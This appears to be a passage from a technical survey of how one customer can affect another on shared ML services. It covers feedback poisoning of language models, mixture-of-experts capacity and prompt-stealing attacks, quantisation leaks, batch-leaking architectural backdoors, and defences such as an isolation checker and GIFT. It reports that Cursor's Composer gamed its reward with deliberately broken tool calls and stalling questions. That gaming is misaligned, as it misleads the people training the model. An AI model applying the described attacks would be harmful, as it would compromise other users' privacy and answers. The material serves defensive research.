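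Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which they can accept with the Tab key. According to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company trains it on which suggestions users accept or reject. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they earned a high reward. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If a user would accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

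$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the model should show it only if $p$ is above 25%.

The company releases a new version of the model and collects data for the next training step in 1.5 to 2 hours. It needs fresh data because the training method assumes the responses are to the current model's suggestions. Jain calls this schedule unusual and writes that most other language model providers train on fixed datasets or paid labelling and release a new model every few months. The post describes no safety or quality check between training and release.

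Cursor used a similar process, with an explicit check before release, for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company collects billions of tokens (the small units of text a language model processes) from users' interactions with the current version and turns the users' responses into rewards. Cursor then updates all the weights, runs the new version through sets of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

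In the company's live comparison with Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to exploit flaws in the reward. The company discarded examples with invalid tool calls, such as malformed requests to read a file, so Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail and thus avoided a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Jackson and colleagues say monitoring caught the second problem.

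Both failures happened without an attacker. Neither post discusses deliberately misleading feedback, so they don't show whether the company filters it. Suppose honest users would accept a certain bad suggestion 10% of the time. Under the simplified Tab reward, the model should not show it. Attackers who always accept it would have to supply one-sixth of all responses to raise its average acceptance rate to 25%. That would be difficult for a suggestion that thousands of programmers see, but it could be much easier for one involving an obscure software library with few users.

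A customer can keep their own data out of training. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that the company doesn't train on customer data if Privacy Mode is on, but may use prompts, edits and code if it is off. Privacy Mode helps keep a customer's data confidential, but it doesn't isolate them from other customers. If they use the same model as everyone else, updates trained on other people's behaviour still change the results they get.

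It isn't clear whether the rapid retraining continues. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes synthetic tasks and a new form of textual feedback, but doesn't mention the five-hour cycle. User data can also reach other people through slower, larger training runs. *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* (So, 2026) quotes the company as saying that Grok 4.5 trained on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data".

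### Changing a language model with votes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied deliberate misuse of feedback. Their attacker is an ordinary user of a chat service whose operator occasionally trains the model on users' upvotes and downvotes. The attacker chooses the prompt and the vote but can't write the response. To get a false response to upvote, the attacker tells the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails. In one example, the false statement says that an invented animal called a "wag" lives in the jungles of Africa. The attacker upvotes the response if it contains the falsehood and downvotes it otherwise.

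The main experiments train on the votes with a method called KTO, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,(r-z_0)\big)\big],\qquad r=\log p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x).$$

The vote $f$ is 1 or −1, and $r$ measures how much more likely the model is to give response $y$ to prompt $x$ than before training. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, $\beta$ is a constant, and $z_0$ is a baseline for how far the model has moved overall. An upvote therefore makes a response more likely and a downvote makes it less likely.

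The coin flip helps because a vote can only reinforce a response that the model gives. Suppose there are two possible responses and the false one has probability $p$. An upvote raises its score in proportion to $1-p$, but the attacker can cast it only in a share $p$ of attempts. The expected effect is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=0.5$. In tests, the coin-flip prompt produced the false response 43% of the time with GPT-5 and 47% with the much smaller Qwen 2.5-7B.

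Hillel and colleagues simulated the attack on small open models, not on a live service. In the standard set-up, they trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 rated responses, 10% of them poisoned, then asked it to choose between a true and a false statement in prompts that did not mention a coin. The share of false answers about the invented entities rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% if the attacker had added the target question to the coin-flip prompt. For false financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market, the share rose from 34% to 80.7%.

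With two options, 51% is about what random guessing would give, so the simpler attack made the model stop preferring the truth about the invented entities but didn't make it clearly prefer the falsehood. The effect was also much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. The model returned to its original answers about both invented entities and financial news with up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time.

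Code was a more worrying exception. The attackers upvoted programs that disabled a check on a website's identity, which can let someone intercept the data. After training with the standard 10% of poisoned examples, the model included this flaw in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to replace a fact.

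The paper also reports similar results with another training method, DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. But its DPO figures are only 11% for two-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones, so the attack seems to depend more on the training method than the paper suggests.

### Delay, dilution and persistence

The slower systems give an operator more opportunity to catch a bad update. The table covers only the safeguards that the sources describe.

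| System | Time between updates | Check before others are affected | What dilutes the attacker's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-batch adaptation | One batch, often well under a second | Filters inside some methods | The rest of the batch and later batches |
| Federated adaptation | One round | A limit on the size of each update | Other clients' updates |
| Cursor Tab | 1.5–2 hours | None described | Up to about 33 million requests per cycle |
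| Cursor Composer | About 5 hours | Test suites | Billions of tokens per cycle |

An operator can run thousands of tests in five hours, but the tests have to cover the behaviour that the attacker changed. The feedback attack barely changed the model's score on a general knowledge benchmark, so the poisoned version could easily pass a check for overall regressions. Tests for particular risks, such as insecure code, would be more likely to catch it.

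A large volume of ordinary feedback doesn't necessarily dilute an attack on a language model. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues explain that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary feedback mostly concerns other subjects and doesn't counteract them. In batch normalisation, by contrast, every image in the batch contributes to the same mean and variance. On a real service, a falsehood about the stock market might attract many corrective votes and one about a little-known company none, so the attack could work best on subjects that few other users ask about.

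Slow retraining can also make the harm last much longer than the harm from an attack through batch statistics, which ends with the batch. A poisoned model release affects everyone who uses it until the operator withdraws it or later training reverses the change. The operator can restore an earlier version if they have kept one, but they first have to notice the problem and identify which release introduced it. Frequent retraining on honest feedback might gradually undo the change, although the main experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* don't test this.

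None of the papers and company pages covered so far describes a commercial service that runs test-time adaptation on each batch of mixed customer traffic. Tab has the fastest cycle of the commercial examples in these sources, at 1.5 to 2 hours. It learns from users' reactions, so one user's request doesn't change the model in time to affect another request in the same batch. Companies rarely describe their serving systems in this much detail, so a service that adapts on every batch could exist unreported.

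## Mixture-of-experts models, where users in one batch compete for capacity

One customer's request can change another customer's answer even if the service freezes its model's weights and computes no batch statistics. This can happen in language models with a *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) design if the service limits how many tokens each part of the model may process, because the tokens in a batch then share a fixed number of places. Language models usually normalise each token separately, so the mechanism behind most of the image attacks is absent.

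### Routing and capacity

In an MoE model, some layers contain several alternative sub-networks, the *experts*, and a small network, the *router*, picks a few of them for each token. For a token $z$, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{MoE}(z)=\sum_{i\in S(z)} g_i(z)\,e_i(z),$$

where $e_i(z)$ is the output of expert $i$, $g_i(z)$ is the weight the router gives it, and $S(z)$ is the set of $k$ experts with the highest weights. Mixtral-8x7B, a model anyone can download, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. It therefore runs about 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters on any one token, which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests.

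Nothing in this formula involves other people's tokens. The dependence comes from a limit that some implementations place on each expert, because a popular expert would otherwise get far more work than the rest. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual capacity as

$$B_e=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{k\,C\,B\,T}{n}\right)$$

for a batch of $B$ sequences with $T$ tokens each and $n$ experts. The constant $C$ sets how much slack there is. At $C=1$, the experts have just enough places if the router spreads the tokens perfectly evenly. When an expert is full, the service either sends further tokens to another expert or drops them. A dropped token skips the expert but still reaches the next layer, through a bypass that adds each layer's input to its output.

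Suppose a batch holds two prompts of two tokens each, the attacker's first and the victim's second. There are two experts, each token uses one, and $C=1$, so each expert has room for two tokens. The router would send both of the victim's tokens to expert 1.

| The attacker's two tokens | Expert 1 processes | Expert 2 processes | Victim's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both suit expert 2 | Both victim tokens | Both attacker tokens | Processed normally |
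| One suits each expert | One from each user | One attacker token | One processed, one dropped |
| Both suit expert 1 | Both attacker tokens | Nothing | Both dropped |

If a victim's token enters the layer with a value of 1.0 and expert 1 would add 0.8, the token leaves with 1.8 in the top row and 1.0 in the bottom row. The victim sent the same prompt each time, so this difference also violates isolation.

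A prompt's position in the batch matters because this kind of routing assigns places from the front of the batch to the back. If the victim's prompt came first, its tokens would keep their places. But when each token uses two experts, the router assigns every token's first choice before any second choices, so an attacker at the back of the batch can still take places that the victim's tokens would have had with their second-choice experts.

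### Overflowing an expert

Hayes and colleagues tested this in what they call a toy setting. By default, Mixtral has no capacity limit and isn't vulnerable, so they added a limit of 38 tokens per expert. The victim's prompt, "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", was the last of eight 12-token prompts in the batch. The attacker supplied the other seven, or 84 of the 96 tokens.

One of the two methods for generating the attacker's inputs was a random search for a wrong answer. It changes a few tokens in each prompt at random and keeps changes that narrow the gap between the correct next token and the most likely wrong one. At the start, the model gave the correct token, "2", a probability of 25.9% and "1" about 20%. One expert was processing 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the victim's. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens filled all 38 places, the victim's token was dropped, and "1"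 became the most likely answer.

Losing one place was enough to change the model's answer partly because the two possible answers were so close. The model was a base version without instruction training, and a more confident model might have kept its answer.

Hayes and colleagues call this attack black-box because it needs only the model's output scores, but those include the scores for the victim's prompt. An attacker who sees only their own results would have to know that prompt and run the search on a copy of it, in batches containing only their own requests. The inputs this search produced also affected two similar sums, causing an error on one and slightly lowering the probability of the right answer on the other.

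The second method, a *denial-of-expert* attack, targets availability rather than a particular error. The search minimises how many of the victim's tokens a chosen expert processes, which requires white-box access. With a limit of 20 tokens, the expert initially processed six of the victim's 12 tokens, and after 28 rounds it processed none. Hayes and colleagues don't report how this affected the answer.

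The random search succeeded when each expert could hold 20% or 40% of the batch's tokens and failed at 50% or more. Each expert can hold a share $kC/n$ of the batch's tokens. At $C=1$, that is 25% for Mixtral and 6.25% for a model that uses eight of 128 experts, as many newer models do. If such a model had a capacity limit, an attacker with a small share of the batch could fill an expert more easily, but each expert would also contribute less to the victim's result.

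Removing the capacity limit eliminates this attack route. Hayes and colleagues also tried a larger limit, a random batch order, and a router that samples experts according to their weights instead of always choosing the top ones. The attack failed each time, but they don't present any of these changes as a guarantee. In a batch of eight, a random order still puts the victim last one time in eight. The tests also used only one prompt and a search method that Hayes and colleagues expect to be extremely inefficient.

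### Learning what the other user wrote

In the buffer-overflow attack, the attacker's input changes the victim's output. Competition for expert capacity can also let the victim's input change the attacker's output, leaking something about the victim's text.

*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with *expert-choice routing*. The router still scores every token for every expert, but each expert takes the $K$ highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. All experts therefore process the same number of tokens, and a token that scores too low for every expert is not processed by any of them.

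The attack relies on tied scores. A token's score depends on the token and the text before it, so if the attacker's prompt matches the victim's up to and including a given token, that token gets the same score in both prompts. The attacker uses other inputs to fill an expert until one place remains, then runs the batch twice, placing their guess before the victim's text in the first run and after it in the second.

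| Score of the attacker's guess | Guess comes first | Victim's text comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the victim's token | Guess keeps the place | Guess keeps the place |
| Lower than the victim's token | Guess is dropped | Guess is dropped |
| Equal, because the guess is right | Guess keeps the place | Guess is dropped |

Only a correct guess makes the attacker's result depend on the order in this way. Once they have one token, they add it to the guess and move on to the next. (Other tokens can also shift when the order changes, so the attacker uses a local copy of the model to rule out false matches.)

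The experiment used the first two blocks of Mixtral-8x7B, with an expert-choice router in place of the original. The secrets were the 1,000 most common English words, with one letter per token. Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of the words and 4,833 of the 4,838 letters, using about 100 queries to the target model per letter.

A realistic secret would be much harder to recover. The attacker had only 27 symbols to try, while Mixtral's full vocabulary has 32,000. Trying them all would take roughly 1,200 times as many queries, though a language model could suggest likely words first. The work on the local copy also grows quickly with the number of layers, because the attacker has to consider every combination of experts a token might have passed through. Two layers of eight experts give $2^{16}$, or 65,536, combinations, but Mixtral's full 32 layers would give $2^{256}$. Yona and colleagues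 say this makes the general attack currently infeasible against real systems.

Checking a complete guess takes far fewer queries, only two. If a clinic's requests differed only in the diagnosis, and there were 50 possible diagnoses, an attacker who knew the wording could try them all in 100 queries.

### What a real service would deny

White-box access is the easiest of the attack's three main assumptions to meet. Many services run models that anyone can download, so the attacker may already have the exact weights. A company can prevent this access by keeping its weights private, but Yona and colleagues believe a less efficient black-box version of the attack is possible.

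Control over placement is much less plausible. The attacker has to decide who comes first in the batch and supply nearly everything else in it. An ordinary service decides the order itself and can shuffle each batch with almost no overhead. Shuffling would prevent the attacker from comparing the two orders under controlled conditions, although they might still find a pattern over many attempts.

The hardest condition to meet would usually be sharing a batch with the same victim input repeatedly. At 100 queries per letter, a five-letter word takes about 500 batches, and the victim's text has to be in every one, but most people send a prompt only once. Automated software that keeps retrying a request could send the same text many times, but the attacker would still have to share a batch with it each time.

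The attack also needs a service that uses expert-choice routing across customers and produces exact ties. Yona and colleagues got those ties by rounding some of the model's internal numbers.

### A leak that doesn't need experts

A more recent attack shows how an attacker might avoid repeated batching. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, exploit *dynamic quantisation*, in which a service rounds activations to fewer digits as it runs the model, to save memory and time. Some software computes one rounding scale for the whole batch. With 256 levels, the scale is

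$$\alpha=\frac{\max(X)-\min(X)}{255},$$

where $X$ holds everyone's activations. If they run from −1 to 1, the service rounds an attacker's activation of 0.32 to about 0.322. If the victim's text raises the maximum to 3, the steps become twice as wide and the same activation becomes about 0.314. Differences like this reach the attacker's output, where they can serve as a fingerprint of the victim's token.

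The attacker records the probability that the service reports for their own top prediction, then tries candidate tokens on a local copy of the model until one produces the same probability. With an open model, the attacker can do this search entirely on their own machine, so they need to share a run of batches with the victim only once. In tests on three small language models, Foerster and colleagues recovered 99.6% to 100% of the tokens, excluding runs that exceeded a four-hour limit. Those made up 4% and 12% of the runs for the two general-purpose models.

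The batches contained two sequences, and the attacker looked for matches to within one part in a million. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same short prompt to a hosted service 20 times, they got noticeably different probabilities, and this variation could hide the signal. The method recovers text one token at a time, but services usually process a whole prompt at once before generating a reply. To simulate the reply correctly, an attacker would probably need to know the prompt that produced it.

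Foerster and colleagues found that vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, used the vulnerable single-scale setting by default in one of its 8-bit modes, as did standard functions in PyTorch and ONNX Runtime. Using a separate scale for each token removes the leak, and many language-model services already do this because it is more accurate and can be faster.

Expert routing can reveal text even to someone who isn't in the batch. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) used traces in shared hardware, such as memory caches, to monitor which experts were active, and reported a 99.8% success rate at inferring private details from synthetic healthcare prompts. The attack requires running code on the victim's machine, which most customers of a language-model service can't do. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) advises operators to protect routing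 records as carefully as the text itself.

### Whether current models work this way

Token dropping appears to be uncommon during inference. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model drops no tokens in training or inference. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states that existing models often avoid dropping tokens at inference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes routing based on each token's own scores, and in the model's early layers a fixed rule picks the experts from the token's identity alone. Neither method depends on other requests. Closed models may work differently.

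*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes training software that still supports token dropping and expert-choice routing. He et al. propose bringing back token dropping at inference, because an MoE layer can't finish until its busiest expert does, and in their measurements that expert could receive over seven times the average load. On one model, dropping the excess tokens made the MoE layers 30% faster and lowered performance by 0.9%.

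Their preferred version drops the tokens with the lowest router scores instead of the last ones in the batch. He and colleagues point out that shuffling the batch then doesn't change which tokens are dropped. A victim's token can still lose its place to an attacker's token with a higher score, so the method doesn't provide isolation.

Other proposals make routing depend on the batch so that the model loads fewer experts from memory. Loading them takes up much of the time a model spends generating text. In a model that uses eight of 128 experts per token, 16 users together need about 82 experts on average. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) guarantees each token only its top few experts and lets it use others if someone else in the batch already needs them. With a batch of 16, this cut the time spent in the MoE layers by 39% on one model and 15% on a larger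 one, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

That accuracy depends on the other users. The table shows benchmark scores when each token is guaranteed three experts.

| Model and benchmark | Own three experts only | Three plus experts others need | Normal eight experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, AIME24 (mathematics) | 51.2 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.4 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
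| Qwen3-235B, AIME24 | 17.5 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, LiveCodeBench | 5.7 | 63.4 | 68.5 |

The first column is a rough guide to what could happen if an attacker filled the rest of the batch with tokens that all used the same few experts, leaving the victim few experts to share. It is only rough because the victim's tokens would also pass through some of the attacker's experts. Oncescu and colleagues don't test an attack. With five guaranteed experts instead of three, sharing makes little difference to the smaller model's scores on these two benchmarks. It still adds about five points to that model's score on a third benchmark, GPQA, and almost 13 points to the larger model's score on LiveCodeBench.

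*XShare* (2026) also selects experts for the batch as a whole, and *BASE* (2026) sets a fixed limit on how many experts the service loads for each batch. With such a limit, users would compete over which experts are loaded rather than for places within one expert. These are research proposals, and the papers don't establish that any commercial service uses them.

### Delaying other users instead

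A service that never drops tokens is still open to a different attack, which slows other users down without changing their answers. Large services often spread the experts over several graphics processors. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *RepetitionCurse* that an attacker with no knowledge of the model can send nearly all of a prompt's tokens to the same few experts by repeating a single token. The processors holding those experts become overloaded, and everyone in the batch has to wait for them.

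With eight processors, the attack increased the time before the first word of a reply by 20% to 148%, depending on the model. Those figures come from batches of only attack prompts, which affect other users by making them queue longer. When half the requests in a batch were ordinary, the increase was 7% to 65%. Huang and colleagues also measured slower replies to their own attack prompts on commercial services, but they kept the request rate low and didn't measure the effect on other customers.

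Placing the most frequently overloaded experts on different processors helped some models, but not those that use only one expert per token, because all the repeated tokens then go to a single processor wherever that expert is. A capacity limit would restrict the delay but bring back the competition for places that Hayes and colleagues exploited. According to He and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3's operators instead keep extra copies of busy experts. This spreads the load without dropping anyone's tokens but takes more hardware.

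## Models built to leak across a batch, and a way to check for leaks

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that someone has deliberately altered to let one customer affect another, unlike the models in the attacks covered so far. A few operations added to its structure connect users in the same batch when a request contains a secret phrase. The paper also presents a program that can prove a model has no such connection. Küchler and colleagues ran it on public models and found hundreds that leak by accident.

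### Who alters the model

The attack has two stages. Before the service deploys the model, someone changes its *graph*, the list of operations that turns inputs into outputs. The change could come from a supplier who publishes a tampered download, an insider, or the company that hosts the model. Later, the attacker sends a request containing the trigger phrase as an ordinary customer. They don't need access to the servers at this stage, but their request must be in the same batch as the victim's.

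Küchler and colleagues regard downloads of tampered models as the main danger, because altering one model is easier than breaking into shared infrastructure and few people inspect the models they download. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) assumes a similar route, in which the victim tests the model only on standard benchmarks and inspects its files in the ordinary way.

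*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced backdoors that hide in a model's architecture instead of its weights. That design and its successors mainly changed the model's answer to the attacker's own input, whereas a backdoor that leaks across a batch targets other users whose inputs are in the same batch.

### What the attacker can do

The backdoor has two parts. A *trigger detector* examines the start of the attacker's prompt and produces a signal $s$, which is 1 if the trigger is there and 0 otherwise. A second component uses that signal to decide whose result goes to whom. In simplified form, if the model computes $y_v$ for the victim and $y_a$ for the attacker, the victim receives

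$$y_v'=(1-s)\,y_v+s\,y_a.$$

When the trigger is present, the victim gets the attacker's result instead of their own. The signal stays on for the whole reply because the detector reads the model's stored record of the prompt.

Küchler and colleagues describe three versions:

- *Set*, the version in the formula, replaces the victim's reply with the reply to the attacker's prompt.
- *Get* copies the victim's reply to the attacker and leaves the victim's copy unchanged, so the victim has no reason to notice.
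- *Steer* pushes the model's internal activations for another user's request in a fixed direction, which changes the kind of reply it gives.

Steering relies on research by Arditi and others, who found that a single direction in a model's activations can correspond to a behaviour such as refusing a request. Adding a vector in that direction can make the model refuse a harmless question. In one of Küchler and colleagues' examples, a user mentions a stomach ache, and the steered model repeatedly answers that it has to report the user to the security team for inappropriate language.

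Neither set nor get reveals the victim's prompt, though the prompt is often easy to guess from the reply. According to the paper, steering can recover the prompt by making the model repeat it. But in the published examples, the repetition appears in the reply sent to the victim, so the attacker would still need a way to read that reply. The repetition might also make the victim suspicious.

### Reliability and normal performance

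The tests used language models, although Küchler and colleagues say the same approach would work on image models. They tested steering on Gemma-2B-IT and Apertus-8B, which handle text, and on Qwen2-VL-2B, which also accepts images. They report that steering achieved its goals with high probability, but it isn't fully predictable because it only influences how the model generates text.

They describe set and get as guaranteed to work once the trigger is active, because these versions copy values from one place to another. They infer this from the design and not from a measured success rate. The guarantee has limits in practice because get copies the probabilities for the next word, not the word itself. If the service always picks the most likely word, the attacker receives the victim's exact reply. But if it picks words at random according to those probabilities, it draws separately for the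 attacker and the victim, so the two texts can differ.

In the published example, the attacker's and victim's requests must also be at fixed places in the batch. If eight requests are put in random order, the attacker's would land in the right place one time in eight, and both the attacker's and a particular victim's would do so one time in 56. But the basic idea doesn't require fixed places, so shuffling the batch wouldn't be a dependable defence.

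The argument that normal performance is unchanged also rests on the design. When $s=0$, the extra operations return every user's own result, so benchmark scores should stay the same. Set and get together add 19 operations to the more than 4,000 in Gemma-2B, and about 8 KB to a 5.7 GB file. An ordinary test set almost certainly won't contain the trigger, but the detector reduces the start of the prompt to a single number, so an unrelated prompt could match the trigger by chance. Küchler and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

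### Following each user's data through the graph

Testing is a poor way to find a connection that stays inactive until someone sends a secret phrase. Küchler and colleagues' *Batch Isolation Checker* instead examines the graph, without needing to know the trigger. It has three stages:

- It labels every input value with the number of the user who sent it, and gives the model's weights a neutral label.
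- It goes through the operations in order and works out which users could have influenced each new value.
- It compares the labels on each output with the user who should receive it, and flags any output that another user could have influenced.

Keeping a full list of users for every value would take a lot of memory, since a batch of 200 users has $2^{200}$ possible combinations. The checker stores only the lowest and highest user numbers that could have influenced a value. When an operation combines two values, it combines their labels by the rule

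$$(a,b)\star(c,d)=\big(\min(a,c),\,\max(b,d)\big).$$

A value depends on one user if the two numbers in its label are equal, and may depend on several if they differ. A value influenced by users 1 and 3 gets the same label as one influenced by users 1, 2 and 3, but this doesn't matter because both are leaks. Weights get the label $(+\infty,-\infty)$, which leaves any label it is combined with unchanged.

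Suppose user 1 sends the numbers 1 and 3, and user 2 sends 2 and 5. The model doubles every number, finds a maximum, and subtracts it from the doubled numbers. The safe version finds a separate maximum for each user, while the leaky version finds one for the whole batch.

| Operation | Safe, user 1 | Safe, user 2 | Leaky, user 1 | Leaky, user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 2, 6; label (1,1) | 4, 10; label (2,2) | 2, 6; label (1,1) | 4, 10; label (2,2) |
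| Find the maximum | 6; label (1,1) | 10; label (2,2) | 10; label (1,2) | 10; label (1,2) |
| Subtract it | −4, 0; label (1,1) | −6, 0; label (2,2) | −8, −4; label (1,2) | −6, 0; label (1,2) |

User 2 gets −6 and 0 from both versions, so a test on these inputs would find nothing wrong with user 2's result. The checker still flags the leaky version because a larger input from user 1 could change that result. If user 1 had sent 9 instead of 3, the shared maximum would have been 18, and user 2 would have got −14 and −8.

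The backdoor fails the check for the same reason. The victim's output is computed from $s$ and $y_a$, which both carry the attacker's label, so the checker flags it even though $s$ is almost always 0.

### What a pass proves

Passing the check proves that users' data is isolated within the graph for a single run of the model. The proof covers both direct copying and indirect influence, such as one user's input deciding which of two values another user receives. Earlier work used language models to search for architectural backdoors, which gives no such guarantee.

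A flag is weaker evidence than a pass, because labels never shrink. If a model added the batch average to every value and then subtracted it, the average would have no effect on the results, but the checker would still flag them. A service might also put several users' text into one long sequence and multiply other people's contributions by zero. The rule for matrix multiplication combines the labels of everything in the sum, including terms multiplied by zero, so this would probably fail the check even if it were safe.

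The proof also covers only the input sizes that the operator checks. Someone could build a backdoor that works only when a batch has exactly 17 requests, for example, so Küchler and colleagues say operators must check every version of the model they deploy. Checking each of the largest models in their survey took less than 30 minutes on a 32-processor machine. A service that allowed every batch size up to 32 and every text length up to 4,096 tokens would have 131,072 combinations, which could take over seven years to check at that speed. Padding requests to eight standard lengths and allowing only eight batch sizes would reduce this to 64 checks, which would take at most 32 hours.

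Several assumptions concern software outside the graph. The server must form batches and return results correctly, and a user's place in the batch must not depend on what anyone sent. The size of each input and output must not reveal anything secret. The software that turns the graph into executable code must translate it faithfully, which operators can't take for granted. Küchler and colleagues cite work by Clifford and others in which a compiler added a backdoor to a harmless model. In *DiTOX*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) looked for accidental faults in a tool that rewrites graphs in ONNX, the file format the checker reads. They note that nobody had systematically tested whether the tool preserves a model's behaviour.

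Even a faithful translation leaves small rounding differences when the batch size changes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that an attacker might use them to learn about a provider's hardware, batch size or load. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested for a more serious consequence, a change in whether a model refuses unsafe requests. It found no overall effect from the make-up of the batch, in a test that could detect a difference of about 4.7 percentage points. A few individual answers did change, more often towards unsafe ones. These changes disappeared in a test with software that does the arithmetic the same way at every batch size. Thinking Machines, SGLang and vLLM all use this approach to make results repeatable, according to *CoRun* (2026).

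### How the check would treat batch normalisation

Whether the checker flags batch normalisation depends on one setting. ONNX's *BatchNormalization* uses a stored mean and variance in its default mode and batch statistics in training mode. In the default mode, each result combines one user's activation with neutral values, so the labels stay separate. In training mode with 200 users, the batch statistics get the label (1,200), which carries over to every normalised activation, so the checker would flag the model.

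The check would also flag MedBN, the defence that replaces the mean with the median. It shows only whether influence is possible, not how large it is, so it can't show that one version is much harder to attack than another.

A self-updating service could pass the check and still not isolate its customers. For example, it might update its weights, or a running average used for normalisation, between batches. If the checker treats these values as part of the model, it gives them the neutral label, even though earlier customers helped to set them. Küchler and colleagues assume that any state handled outside the graph leaks nothing, which excludes attacks through carried-over state. To catch these attacks, an operator would need to label the stored values with the users who influenced them.

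### What the survey found

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In May 2025 the collection held 546 repositories, of which they used the 519 with permissive licences. Many contain the same model at several levels of numerical precision, so the researchers kept only the 8-bit and 16-bit versions. That left 1,680 files, about a terabyte of data.

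| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proven free of leaks between users | 361 | 21% |
| Leak found | 269 | 16% |
| No verdict | 1,050 | 63% |

A file could get no verdict if it failed a validity test, if the checker couldn't determine the size of every value, or if the graph contained an operation the checker had no rule for. The survey therefore doesn't show how common leaks are among public models in general. Of the 630 files with a verdict, 43% leaked, but including 8-bit versions affects that figure because of what caused the leaks.

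The paper traces the leaks to dynamic quantisation with one rounding scale for the whole batch, and doesn't report finding a deliberate backdoor. The leaks come from ONNX's *DynamicQuantizeLinear* operation, which converts activations to 8-bit numbers. The 16-bit version of the same model may well avoid the problem, since it doesn't need this conversion.

Foerster and colleagues showed how to exploit this leak about a year after Küchler and colleagues thought it might be difficult. An attacker could also use the scale to affect a victim's results. If everyone's activations lie between −1 and 1, the operation can use all 256 levels for them. If an attacker's input produces an activation of 100, the steps become about 0.4 wide, and only seven levels remain for everyone else. Whether an attacker could produce such an extreme value depends on the model, and the survey didn't test this.

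### Leaks outside the graph

Even if a model passes the check, faulty or compromised software around it can still leak one customer's data to another. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on vLLM in *Here is a GIFT*. They used a known security flaw to make the server give every request the stored text data of the first one. Two simulated users then introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, and both received a reply greeting Alice. The model was unaltered, so checking its graph would not have revealed the problem.

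A system called GIFT tracks who owns each piece of data while the service is running. Before each operation on the graphics processor, a separate monitor checks whose data the operation would read and where the result would go, and blocks the operation if it would mix different users' data. To keep this fast, the monitor records one owner for each block of memory instead of labelling every number. It also does this bookkeeping on the main processor while the graphics processor runs earlier operations.

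GIFT reduced the number of requests vLLM could handle by up to 4.1%. A version that also protects users from the company running the servers reduced it by up to 10.7%, mostly because the hardware encrypts data travelling to and from the graphics processor. The rules still take manual work. Shi and colleagues wrote them for 29 families of operations and used a program-analysis tool to check them against the code.

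GIFT is designed to keep data private. It doesn't cover the correctness of results or side channels, such as how long a reply takes. But its monitor requires every piece of private data to have exactly one owner, so it would presumably have to reject a rounding scale computed from several users' activations. An operator would probably have to change the model before running one of the 269 leaking files under GIFT.

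## Serving each customer separately: what it costs and what it leaves open

An operator can avoid combining different customers' data instead of relying on robust statistics or a check of the model's graph. How well this works depends on what the service separates, since it can give each customer their own batches and still update one shared model. The table shows which routes between customers each design closes.

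| Design | Batch statistics | Same-batch update | Carried-over state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-customer batches, one shared model that keeps updating | closed | closed | open |
| Mixed batches, separate statistics for each customer, shared updates | closed | open | open |
| Mixed batches and shared statistics, separate scales and shifts | open | open, through the statistics | open, through the statistics |
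| Separate statistics with separate scales and shifts, or a full copy of the model for each customer | closed | closed | closed |
| Mixed batches, everything reset after each batch | open | open | closed |
| Single-customer batches, everything reset after each batch | closed | closed | closed |
| One input at a time, one shared model that keeps updating | closed | closed | open |
| One input at a time, everything reset after each | closed | closed | closed |
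| No adaptation | closed | closed | closed |

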